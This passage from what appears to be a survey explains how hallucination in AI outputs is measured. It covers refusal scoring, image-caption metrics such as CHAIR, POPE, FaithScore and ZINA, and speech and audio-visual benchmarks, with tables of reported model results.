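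Measuring coverage requires a list of what the output should mention. Making that list takes the most work, and a description for a blind pedestrian would need a different list from one for an insurance claim. Without a list, an evaluator can at least publish the average number of claims per output alongside the hallucination rate. A drop in that rate from 20% to 10% means something different if the captions also became half as long.

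Reporting the two figures in separate columns lets readers decide how bad an invention is compared with an omission. Merging them into one number, such as an F1 score, fixes that weighting in advance. If the share of supported claims is treated as precision and coverage as recall, the long caption gets an F1 of 0.80 and the short one 0.33, even though the short caption is better for some uses.

### Refusals

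Declining to answer is the extreme case of saying less. "I can't tell from this photo" makes no claim about what the photo shows, and the three averages treat it differently. It adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the claim-level rate. The response-level rate counts it as an output with no hallucinations. The average per-response rate is undefined unless the metric has a rule for responses with no claims, because the rate for this response is 0/0.

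The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 with a hallucination. Model B answers 60, 54 correctly and 6 with a hallucination, and declines the other 40.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 30/100 = 30% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Counted as outputs without hallucination | 30/100 = 30% | 6/100 = 6% |
| Counted as errors | 30/100 = 30% | 46/100 = 46% |

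The safest option is to report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately (70, 30 and 0 against 54, 6 and 40), so that readers can calculate any of these rates. *CalibraRL* (2026), a training method for models that answer from documents, uses the same three categories and tries to discourage unnecessary refusals as well as wrong answers. *HumaniBench* counts the refusal "Uncertain" as wrong for accuracy but does not penalize it in the scores for bias and harmful content.

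Sometimes a refusal is the only correct response. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues includes a set of impossible questions, such as one asking for the last digit of pi. GPT-5 failed on 68.5% of this set, and most of the open models failed on 95% or more. Counting every refusal as an error would penalise the few correct responses.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading encourages hallucination. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They think new hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards continue to reward guessing.

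Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the preprint prints 2, which does not fit its formula) and 9 at 0.9.

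Of the two models above, A leads by 70 to 54 under conventional grading. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, B leads by 48 to 40, and with a penalty of 3, B leads by 36 to −20. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a particular use, which the designers of a general benchmark can't know. Kalai and colleagues accept that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary but argue that stating them at least makes the grading fair.

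Stating a threshold does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) studies this in open models, with the penalty corrected to 3 and several wordings of the rule. One wording gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the same rule on a different scale, because answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 75%. A model that behaves differently under the two wordings is therefore not just maximising its expected score.

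The proposal by Kalai and colleagues is mainly about single questions, but its scoring can be applied to captions if each supported claim earns one point and each unsupported claim loses t/(1 − t) points. The long street caption, with eight supported claims and two unsupported ones, scores 6 at t = 0.5, and the short one scores 2. At t = 0.75 both score 2, and at t = 0.9 the long one falls to −10. A scorer would still have to limit the points to details on the list, or a model could earn them by stating obvious details, such as that the sky is above the street.

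Hedging is only a weak sign that a language model's answer is wrong, which is a reason not to count hedged answers as partial refusals. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing. If a scorer had treated every hedged answer as a refusal, three quarters of the wrong answers would still have counted as errors, and about one in nine correct answers would have lost credit.

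## Scoring text written about images

Every rate described so far requires verdicts on claims, which researchers get in four main ways for text about images. Object matching compares the nouns in a caption with a list of what the photo contains. Yes/no probing asks the model questions about the photo instead of checking a caption. Claim checking splits the text into small statements and tests each one against the image. Span tagging marks the exact words that are wrong.

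### Object matching: CHAIR

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, takes a caption and a list of the objects in the photo. It covers only the 80 types of object labelled in COCO, a public collection of everyday photos. The method that Rohrbach and colleagues published has four steps:

1. Split the caption into words and make each word singular.
2. Use a fixed list of synonyms to turn words into COCO types, so that "player" becomes "person". Keep two-word names together, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog.
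3. List what is in the photo by combining COCO's labels with the objects that people named in their own captions of it.
4. Count every object in the caption that is not on this list as hallucinated.

Two figures come out:

- CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s are the claim-level and response-level rates, restricted to objects. In the caption that put the woman with the cell phone on a bench, the script finds three objects: a person (from "woman"), a cell phone and a bench. The photo has no bench, so CHAIR_i is 1/3, and the caption counts as hallucinated for CHAIR_s. The script ignores "talking" and "sitting". It would also ignore a wrong colour, a wrong number of people or an invented lamp post, because none of these is a COCO object. *THRONE* (2024), a later benchmark, points out that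 CHAIR_i is one minus precision, so it ignores the objects a caption leaves out.

CHAIR was still in regular use in 2026, often on just 500 COCO photos. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, used it to test a method that blocks doubtful objects while a model is writing. Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), in *ReWEIGH the Evidence*, used it for a method that makes words with weak visual support less likely. Both papers give scores for the same two unmodified models:

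| Model | Tested by | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wang and Lai | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| | Jeong and colleagues | 52.6% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Wang and Lai | 34.4% | 7.6% |
| | Jeong and colleagues | 31.6% | 9.6% |

For Qwen2.5-VL, one paper reports the higher CHAIR_s and the other the higher CHAIR_i. With 500 captions, chance alone can move CHAIR_s by about four points in either direction, and differences in prompts or length limits can add to that. A gap of two or three points between papers is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Comparisons within one paper, on the same photos, are more reliable.

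The scores also look much worse than those from 2018, when models wrote single-sentence captions and between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the main test set contained an invented object. In Wang and Lai's tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 118 tokens per caption and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 402. Longer captions give a model more chances to make mistakes, and *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) confirms earlier findings that invented objects tend to come late in a caption.

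CHAIR_i also depends on repetition. In Wang and Lai's tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B named 1,232 real objects and 431 invented ones, counting each object once per photo, so about 26% were invented. Its CHAIR_i was only 14%, probably because the script counts every mention and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Repetition can also raise CHAIR_i. When Jeong and colleagues removed the upper limit on their method's penalty, LLaVA-1.5-7B began to repeat itself. CHAIR_s fell from the unmodified model's 52.6% to 39.2%, but CHAIR_i nearly doubled to 29.7%.

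The script's false alarms are a bigger problem for current models. It matches words without regard to context, so the colour orange counts as a fruit. Wang and Lai found that it also reads "seated" and "tied" as objects (a seat and a tie) and counts the dog in "no dog". These three kinds of mistake account for 127 of the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR found in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, but only 9 of the 431 it found in LLaVA-1.5-7B's. Removing them reverses the order of the two models:

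| Model | CHAIR_s as published | CHAIR_s without the miscounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.8% | 46.0% |

The miscounts also hide progress. With Wang and Lai's method at its strictest setting, Qwen3-VL-8B had a CHAIR_s of 24.4%, or 2.6% without the miscounts. Of the 137 hallucinations that CHAIR still counted, 123 were mistakes by the script. Chen, Yang and colleagues use CHAIR's labels to test detectors based on a model's internal signals, and they drop "orange" from their main results because of such miscounts.

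### Yes/no probing: POPE and FINER

POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem of interpreting captions. It gives the model a photo and asks questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the photo and half are about absent ones. There are three ways of choosing the absent objects, shown here with made-up examples for the photo of broccoli without a fork:

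| Type | How POPE picks the absent object | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | at random | a surfboard |
| Popular | from the most common objects in the whole photo collection | a chair |
| Adversarial | from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photo | a fork |

The adversarial questions test for the same tendency that led captioning models to write "fork". Scoring is simple because a program only has to read "yes" or "no", and a model can't improve its score by writing less. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy.

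But POPE no longer separates models well. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) list scores between 86% and 90% for several models, and some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels in the benchmark. Their own benchmark tests finer details. In a preliminary test, they asked InternVL-3.5-14B seven questions about each photo. The easiest was about a single absent object, such as a wolf in a photo of a cat. The harder ones described the real cat at length but got one detail wrong, such as the colour of the chair it was sitting on. On one set of 320 photos, accuracy fell from about 80% on the easiest questions to about 20% on the three hardest.

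The correct answer in that test was always "no", so a model that answered "no" every time would have scored 100%. The main benchmark prevents this by pairing questions. In one pair, the first question is "Can you see cat and pillar in this image?", and the correct option is "No, but I can see cat and door frame". The second question is about the cat and the door frame, and the correct option starts with "Yes". Each question has five options and the model must answer both questions correctly, so random guessing would score 4% on average.

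The questions cover objects, attributes and relations, and another set of "what" questions each contain a false detail. For example, "What is looking out of the door with a light gray color?" refers to a dark green door, and the right answer corrects the colour. The table compares POPE accuracy with the share of correct pairs on the version of FINER that uses COCO photos. The last row has no POPE result.

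| Model | POPE | Objects | Attributes | Relations | "What" questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 88.2% | 25.3% | 13.0% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 69.2% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 28.9% |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5% | 74.5% | 68.1% | 47.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 75.7% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 58.2% |

LLaVA-1.6 scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL on POPE but far lower on FINER. Some of the drop from POPE to FINER comes from stricter scoring, which requires a model to get both questions in a pair right. A model that gets 88% of single questions right would get both right about 77% of the time if its errors were independent, so the stricter scoring explains little of LLaVA-1.6's fall to 25.3%. FINER's questions are also harder because they have five options instead of two. Language models wrote FINER's wrong details and people checked only samples,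 so some of those details may actually be in the picture. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

Neither benchmark measures what a model writes when nobody asks about a particular object. Wang and Lai compared models' captions with their answers to direct questions. They asked each of two models, in separate questions, whether the objects named in its own captions were in the image. The models answered "no" for 44–62% of the objects they had invented.

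Methods meant to reduce hallucination can therefore improve one kind of score and not the other. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, PAI, which increases a model's attention to the image, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_s from 52.6% to 42.4%. On the yes/no questions of another benchmark, AMBER, it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%. Xiao and colleagues report that training OmniLMM on feedback from other models raised its score on HaloQuest, a test with free-form answers, from 39.9 to 62.4 but lowered its POPE accuracy slightly, from 88.0% to 87.7%.

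Probing suits uses where people mostly ask a model specific questions about a picture, but for captions and reports, someone has to check the text itself.

### Claim checking: FaithScore and UniHD

CHAIR checks the text but only for 80 types of object. By 2023, language models were good enough to split any answer into claims, and Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FAITHSCORE*, used this to build a score that needs no human labels or captions for the image. It takes an image, a question and the model's answer, and works in three steps:

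1. ChatGPT cuts the answer at its punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. "A man is ironing clothes" is descriptive. A remark that people usually iron indoors is analytical, and the score ignores it.
2. ChatGPT splits the descriptive pieces into claims about objects, colours, counts, relations and other details.
3. A model that takes both images and text decides whether the image supports each claim.

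FaithScore is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, so it is one minus the claim-level rate. In the paper's example, a man is ironing on the back of a car. Descriptions from two models each yield five claims: there is a man, there are clothes, there is a car, the man is ironing clothes, and he is standing on a particular part of the car. The description that places him on the back scores 100%, while the one that places him on the front scores 80%. CHAIR would give both descriptions a perfect score, because the only COCO objects in those claims are the man and the car.

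Each step can go wrong. If ChatGPT labels a descriptive piece as analytical, the score omits any false claims in it. Jing and colleagues compared ChatGPT's labels with human ones on 1,382 pieces, and 90.7% matched. They also tested seven versions of the verifier on 1,380 claims. The best, LLaVA-1.5, agreed with the human verdict on 85.1% of them.

Jing and colleagues then used LLaVA-1.5 to score six models on 1,000 images, including LLaVA-1.5 itself, which came first with a FaithScore of 0.857. About 14% of its claims were therefore counted as unsupported, which is roughly the verifier's own error rate. The ranking might well be right, but a model that misreads an image while describing it may misread it in the same way while checking. Jing and colleagues argue that a verifier only has to give a short answer, and models hallucinate less in short answers. Wang and Lai's results support this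 only in part. The two models they tested, one of which was LLaVA-1.5-7B, rejected many of their own hallucinations but confirmed the other 38–56%.

FaithScore still came closer to human judgement than the older scores did. Annotators rated answers for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with FaithScore, 0.20 with CLIPScore and 0.17 with CHAIR. CHAIR was at a disadvantage because it was built for captions, and the answers included conversations and explanations as well as descriptions. A correlation of 0.48 is modest, so FaithScore is a weak guide to the quality of any single answer.

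Like CHAIR, it does not penalise omissions, and models that mention more objects score lower. InstructBLIP, for instance, scored 0.895 on answers that mentioned one object and 0.662 on answers that mentioned ten.

A verifier that relies on its own view of the image has trouble with small print and with facts about the world. UniHD, the program that checked the description of the two footballers, tries to fix this with outside tools. Chen, Wang and colleagues built it in 2024 around either GPT-4V or Gemini, the leading multimodal models at the time. It has four steps:

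1. The model extracts claims from the text.
2. For each claim, it writes questions for the tools that could help, or "none" if a tool is unnecessary.
3. The tools run at the same time. One finds objects and draws boxes around them, one reads text in the image, and one searches the web. For attributes such as colour, the "tool" is GPT-4V or Gemini again, answering a direct question.
4. The model gets the image, the claims and everything the tools found, and gives each claim a verdict with a reason.

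To check the claim about the player's red shirt, the object finder searched for "athlete" and "uniform" and found two of each. GPT-4V received the question "What color is the uniform of the athlete on the right side?" The claim about his club went to the text reader instead.

To test such checkers, Chen, Wang and colleagues made MHaluBench, a set of model outputs with a human verdict on every claim. It includes 200 captions and 200 answers to questions about images, all written by three open models, as well as 220 generated images. Three annotators judged the claims, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82. The table gives macro F1 on claims from the captions and answers:

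| Method | With GPT-4V | With Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model alone | 75.0 | 62.3 |
| The model alone, with two worked examples in the prompt | 79.1 | 74.7 |
| UniHD | 81.6 | 77.4 |

Adding two worked examples to the prompt improved the results more than the tools did. With GPT-4V, UniHD scored only 2.6 points higher than the prompt with examples. The tools helped most where the model lacked information. On hallucinated claims, F1 rose by 9.9 points for facts about the world and 5.0 points for text in the image, but by only 0.3 points for attributes, where the tool was in effect GPT-4V itself. These figures exclude any errors in splitting the text into claims, because UniHD received the benchmark's ready-made claims.

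Tools can introduce errors of their own. In one case, the object finder reported a water fountain that was not there, and GPT-4V accepted the result. In another, the text reader correctly returned "POLICA MILITAR" for the back of a police car, but GPT-4V passed the claim that it read "POLICIA MILITAR", on the grounds that the intended meaning was clear despite the missing letter.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both systems, but later methods still split the text into claims, gather evidence and judge each claim. OmniHallu applies the same approach to video and audio.

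### Span tagging: ZINA

A metric that judges whole claims would mark "The man is standing on the front of a car" as wrong without identifying "front" as the only error. *ZINA* takes a caption, the image and a detailed caption written by a person, and returns the wrong words, the type of each error and a suggested correction.

Earlier taggers had a language model copy out the whole caption and insert tags, so one misplaced tag could spoil the rest of the output. ZINA divides the work between two models, both based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The first lists the wrong words and the type of each error, an ordinary program inserts the tags, and the second model reviews each tag in context and proposes a correction. The two-model version reached an F1 of 45.2, compared with 21.9 for a single model trained to do everything.

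Training and testing such a system requires captions with every error marked. ZINA introduces a data set called VisionHall, in which 211 annotators marked errors in 6,854 captions that twelve models wrote for 4,759 images. The paper also presents 20,000 artificial examples, which a language model produced by inserting errors into correct captions. These examples imitate how one mistake leads to others. For example, if a caption mentions apples that aren't in the image, a later sentence may say where the apples are.

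VisionHall gives an idea of how much a score limited to objects leaves out. This is how the errors in the real captions break down:

| Error type | Share of errors | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 41.6% | 1.5 |
| Attribute | 31.1% | 1.3 |
| Number | 10.5% | 1.2 |
| Relation | 9.1% | 1.8 |
| Fact | 4.6% | 3.0 |
| Text | 3.2% | 1.8 |

More than half of the errors do not involve a wrong object, so CHAIR would miss them even if its list covered every object. The average factual error, often a name, is tagged with twice as many words as the average object error, so it would get twice the weight in an error rate that counted wrong words instead of wrong passages.

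The detection results on VisionHall are low for every system:

| System | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| ZINA | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o without the image | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without ZINA's training | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.8 |

Tagging errors, where the F1 was 45, is much harder than checking claims on MHaluBench, where scores are about 80. A tagger has to find the wrong words among a hundred or more and name the type of error, while a claim checker chooses between two verdicts. ZINA had a claim-level macro F1 of 83.1 on the captions and answers in MHaluBench, slightly above UniHD's 81.6. ZINA's main weakness is missing errors, which its developers attribute to an overly cautious reviewer.

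GPT-4o's score fell by only 2.4 points without the image, so most of its success came from comparing the caption with the human-written one. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o checks a caption against a picture. ZINA uses the human caption too, so its result on VisionHall doesn't show how well it would do on a photo that nobody has described. The design relies on human captions because object detectors and text recognition tools make too many mistakes to serve as evidence. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it rules out most everyday uses.

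A system that corrects text may also change words that were right. In one example, GPT-4o shortened "ticket vending machines" to "ticket machines" while fixing other errors. ZINA avoids this by using a program, rather than a language model, to copy the untagged words.

### One caption, four methods

Suppose a photo shows a dog on a red sofa with a child next to it. The wall is bare and there is no cat. A model writes, "Two dogs sit on an orange sofa below a painting, and a cat sleeps on the floor." The table shows what each method could find if its verifier made no mistakes.

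| Problem | Object matching | Yes/no probing | Claim checking | Span tagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cat is invented | found | only if a question asks about a cat | found | marks "cat" |
| The painting is invented | missed, not a COCO object | only if a question asks about a painting | found | marks "painting" |
| There is one dog, not two | missed | only with detailed questions | found | marks "Two" |
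| The sofa is red | flagged as an invented fruit | only with detailed questions | found | marks "orange" |
| The caption leaves out the child | missed | a question can show whether the model sees the child | missed | missed |

CHAIR finds four objects here (dog, orange, sofa and cat) and counts two as hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 50%. The flag on "orange" matches a real error only by chance, because the script would have flagged the word even if the sofa were orange. Claim checking and span tagging find the same four errors, but tagging also shows an editor which words to replace.

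The probing column shows how the model answers questions about the image, which can differ from what it writes in a caption. A model may correctly answer that there is no cat and still have written this caption, which mentions one. It may also correctly answer that there is a child, even though the caption omits the child.

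## Scoring text written from speech, sound and video

A photo has countless correct descriptions, but a clear recording of speech has only about one correct transcript. That should make transcripts easy to score. The standard measure is word error rate (WER), for which a program lines up the output with a transcript that a person typed and counts the differences:

WER = (substituted + inserted + deleted words) / (words in the correct transcript)

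### What word error rate hides

Suppose a nurse says, "She has had a mild cough since Monday, no fever". One speech recognition program transcribes this ten-word sentence as "She has had a mild cuff since Monday, no favour". Another produces "She has had a mild cough since Monday, no fever, takes warfarin". The first transcript has two substituted words and the second has two inserted ones, so both have a word error rate (WER) of 20%.

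A reader can see that "cuff" and "favour" are wrong and can probably guess the right words. Nothing in the second transcript looks wrong, but the nurse never mentioned warfarin, a blood thinner. In a 1,500-word consultation, this error would add only 0.13 points to the WER. The danger grows when another program turns the transcript into a clinical note or a police report.

The best-known real cases come from Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) studied its output on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder, and found a hallucination rate of about 1%. Roughly 40% of those hallucinations contained violent or otherwise harmful content.

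### The hallucination error rate

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, cite that work and propose a hallucination error rate (HER) to report alongside WER. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the reference transcript and the program's output and chooses one of three categories:

- **Hallucination error:** the output contains invented material or changes the meaning significantly. In one example from the prompt, the reference has a patient taking paracetamol and resting, and the output has the patient taking amoxicillin and undergoing surgery.
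- **Non-hallucination error:** the output contains misheard words, bad grammar or repeated nonsense, such as "Miller made her" for "A millimeter".
- **No error:** the output means the same as the reference, even if the wording differs.

HER is the number of outputs in the first category divided by the number of all outputs, which makes it a response-level rate.

Some of the prompt's categories overlap. If a program drops "no" from "no fever", the error is both an omission, which the prompt lists as a non-hallucination error, and a reversal of meaning, which it lists as a hallucination.

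Atwany and colleagues tested 20 models on up to 1,000 clips from each of several data sets. The table compares Whisper large v3 with a version of wav2vec2, an older design with no separate component for writing text.

| Recordings | Whisper WER | Whisper HER | wav2vec2 WER | wav2vec2 HER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Conversation from YouTube | 15.5% | 7.9% | 43.4% | 6.2% |
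| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% | 47.9% | 13.7% |
| Legal proceedings | 18.8% | 15.4% | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% | 63.0% | 19.6% |
| Speech with adversarial noise | 33.3% | 49.8% | 100.1% | 96.5% |

Whisper has almost the same WER on the medical and legal recordings, but its HER is more than three times as high on the legal ones. On the YouTube conversations, wav2vec2 has nearly three times Whisper's WER but a similar HER. Some of the high WER for air traffic control comes from formatting, because a model that writes "23" where the reference has "two three" is marked wrong even though its transcript is correct.

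Adversarial noise, which attackers design to mislead a recogniser, increased errors the most. Ordinary distortion had less effect, although changes of pitch and speed still raised both error rates considerably in Whisper and a similar model. HER also rose on unfamiliar audio, and the rise had a correlation of 0.91 with each data set's distance from the audiobooks in the models' internal representations.

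All of this depends on GPT-4o mini's verdicts, which Atwany and colleagues checked on 500 outputs. Two people gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini agreed with a person 60% of the time. It agreed more often with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%), so the two models may share mistakes. These figures are not corrected for chance. The sample consisted of outputs with a WER above 60% and some that the researchers had deliberately mismatched, so it provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on nearly correct transcripts, where an invented phrase is hardest to notice.

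### Newer measures for transcripts

A stricter test needs people who listen to the recordings. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators check 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls. Each clip had transcripts from seven recognisers that ranked among the best in mid-2025, and the annotators marked words with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. By that definition, writing "hypertension" for "hypotension" is a mishearing, not a hallucination, however serious the consequences. Under HER, it could count as a hallucination because it changes the meaning.

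The share of clips with a hallucination ranged from 21.4% for CrisperWhisper, a modified Whisper, to 43.8% for Whisper large v2. Whisper large v3 was at 23.8%. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Many of the hallucinations were short stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay", and each model's ten most frequent phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations on average. But even for the three models with the mildest errors, GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations as severe.

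HALAS confirms that word error rate (WER) is a mediocre detector of hallucinations. WER and most similar measures had an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8 for separating transcripts with hallucinations from the rest, and some transcripts with hallucinations had a WER as low as 6.25%, or one error per sixteen words.

Language-model judges do worse. When GPT-4o mini compared Whisper large v3's output with the correct transcript, much as it does for HER, its precision was 30% and its recall was 63%. Some of the false alarms may be mishearings that changed the meaning, which HALAS's definition excludes, but these can't explain why the judge missed more than a third of the transcripts with invented words. A difference of a few points in HER between two recognisers is therefore weak evidence about which one invents more.

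The reference transcripts can also be wrong. Annotators often found mistakes in the ones that came with the earnings calls, and Barański and colleagues had to correct these mistakes. A judge given only the text would have counted the resulting mismatches as the recogniser's errors.

*Hallucination Benchmark* (2025) introduced SHALLOW, which replaces the single verdict with four groups of scores: lexical, phonetic, morphological and semantic. According to *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), one part of the semantic score slides windows of different lengths along the two transcripts to find local differences in meaning. Another part compares the whole transcripts, using the distance between their sentence vectors, a text-similarity score and a model's estimate of whether one text follows from the other.

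When a recogniser does well, SHALLOW's scores correlate with word error rate (WER) and add little information. The correlation weakens as WER increases, so SHALLOW is most informative about poor recordings. But it measures how far the output departs from the reference, and a bad mishearing could cause a large departure as easily as invented content could.

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried to separate the two by requiring a hallucination to be both fluent and unrelated in meaning to the reference. Their method applies fixed thresholds to WER, similarity in meaning and a measure of fluency. When Atwany and colleagues tested it, its labels matched GPT-4o mini's only 10% of the time.

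Some errors fall between mishearing and invention. When a sound is unclear, a speech recogniser may write the phrase that is more common in text. *MondegreensEval* isolates this effect with 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly the same but mean different things, and counts how often a recogniser writes the wrong one.

### Invented sounds

Sounds such as rain, footsteps and slamming doors have no correct transcript, so checking the claim "a dog barks" requires other information about which sounds are in the recording. Most benchmarks take that information from a short written description.

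Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* that audio captions typically mention only one event. If the caption reads "a dog whimpers" and a model reports barking, the model may have invented the bark, or the annotator may have left it out. Rohrbach and colleagues solved the same problem for photos by combining captions with object labels, but comparable labels for sound are scarce. Sound is hard to label because annotators have to listen in real time, sounds overlap, and rain can be hard to tell from frying without a picture. CrossCheckGPT avoids the need for labels by comparing the outputs of several models.

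Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026), in *MISHAP-Bench*, avoid part of the problem by choosing the false claim themselves. They had a model write four misleading questions about each of 3,000 clips, divided equally between music, environmental sound and speech. Half of the 12,000 questions concern the clip, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of only a doorbell. The other half concern facts about the world, such as who recorded a clip of breaking glass and with which microphone.

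The models answer in their own words. A language model then judges each answer using the question, the clip's description and a rubric stating what would make an answer to that question hallucinated or grounded. An answer of "two meows" is easy to judge. If the tested model writes that there is no cat, only a doorbell and distant traffic, the judge has to check the claim about traffic against a description that may not mention it. The descriptions vary in quality because some come from annotators and others from the people who uploaded the clips. For speech, they are only transcripts, which give no information about background noise.

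Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of ten models tested, hallucinated in 36.5% of its answers. That figure covers both halves of the benchmark, not just invented sounds. Every question was designed to induce hallucination. Seven annotators labelled 1,000 answers, and the researchers used these labels to revise the rubrics and the judge's instructions. Agreement between the judge and people on those same answers would therefore overstate the judge's accuracy on new ones.

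Earlier tests of audio models, including most of *HalluAudio* (2026), rely on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. These are easier to score, but Soi and colleagues point out that a model can choose the right option and still add invented details in its explanation.

### When a model "hears" what it only sees

Video adds a second source of error, because a model may infer sounds from the image. For example, it may report barking because a dog is in view, and in most videos it would be right.

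Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, tested models on 500 videos, half of which had a soundtrack from a different video. They told each model to describe what it saw and heard, and a language model judge compared each description with human captions of the picture and of the sound. The judge's scores for sound had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% for sound on the ordinary videos and 23% on the mismatched ones. The score combines inventions with omissions, because a model that invents a sound, such as an engine, usually also leaves out the real one, such as a siren.

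The model's internal representations contained much of the missing information. When translated into words, these representations matched the real sounds 61% of the time. Blocking the later stages of the model from using the picture also improved its descriptions of the sound. On ordinary videos, blocking the sound barely affected these descriptions, apparently because the model could infer the sounds from the picture. A test of whether a model uses the sound therefore has to use videos in which sound and picture disagree.

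*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions in which one stream supplies a false clue about the other. For example, the question may be whether a bird singing off-screen is visible, or whether a silent dog in view is making a sound. The benchmark has 2,136 videos, nearly half of them with a swapped soundtrack, and 5,302 yes/no questions. It also includes questions about whether sound and picture match, and a captioning task. The right answer is "yes" for exactly half of the questions. The table shows accuracy for three of the six models.

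| Model | Is it visible? | Is it making a sound? | "Yes" answers about sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PandaGPT (best) | 58.5% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.1% | 50.2% | 100% |
| X-InstructBLIP (worst) | 18.1% | 16.3% | 77.0% |

Video-LLaMA said "yes" almost every time, so its 50% score does not show that it could tell which answer was right. X-InstructBLIP scored far below chance, possibly because some of its answers were neither "yes" nor "no". PandaGPT improved to 65.0% on the first kind of question when it received the video without sound, and to 64.1% on the second when it received the sound without video. The false clues therefore explain some of its errors, but it still made most of them without those clues.

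Leng and colleagues ask two questions about each of their 1,200 clips, one about something present and one about something absent, for a total of 2,400. They sort the clips into six groups by the likely cause of error. In one group, the picture suggests a sound that never occurs, as when a hammer is in view but the soundtrack contains only speech and birdsong. In another, the video defies common sense. One clip shows someone skateboarding with their fingers, which have tiny shoes on them, and the question is whether there are shoes on feet.

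There are two scores. Perception accuracy is the share of present things to which the model says "yes", and hallucination resistance is the share of absent things to which it says "no". These are results for four of the six models that handled both sound and video:

| Model | Perception accuracy | Hallucination resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 71.7% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 88.4% | 64.2% |
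| Reka Core | 63.7% | 80.9% |
| GroundingGPT | 96.6% | 14.3% |

GroundingGPT is the worst overall, and its high perception accuracy comes from answering "yes" to nearly every question. VideoLLaMA2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash tie for best if the two scores count equally, but they make opposite kinds of mistakes. When a sound suggested a sight that was absent, Gemini correctly rejected it 86.5% of the time, but it rejected only 36.5% of the absent sounds that a sight suggested. Leng and colleagues attribute this gap to training data with far more pictures than sound.

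### Speech that does not match the picture

Speech can describe things that happened earlier, will happen later or never appear in the video, whereas a dog's bark indicates little more than that a dog is there. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle such speech in cooking videos, where a narrator may explain how to roll out dough while the picture shows something else. It measures accuracy on 2,405 questions in six tasks. The table gives the best and worst of the six models, along with Qwen3-Omni, a recent open model.

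| Question | Guessing | video-SALMONN (worst) | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro (best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the speech describe what the video shows? | 50% | 52.1% | 55.1% | 93.1% |
| Is this object visible? | 50% | 49.8% | 79.5% | 86.1% |
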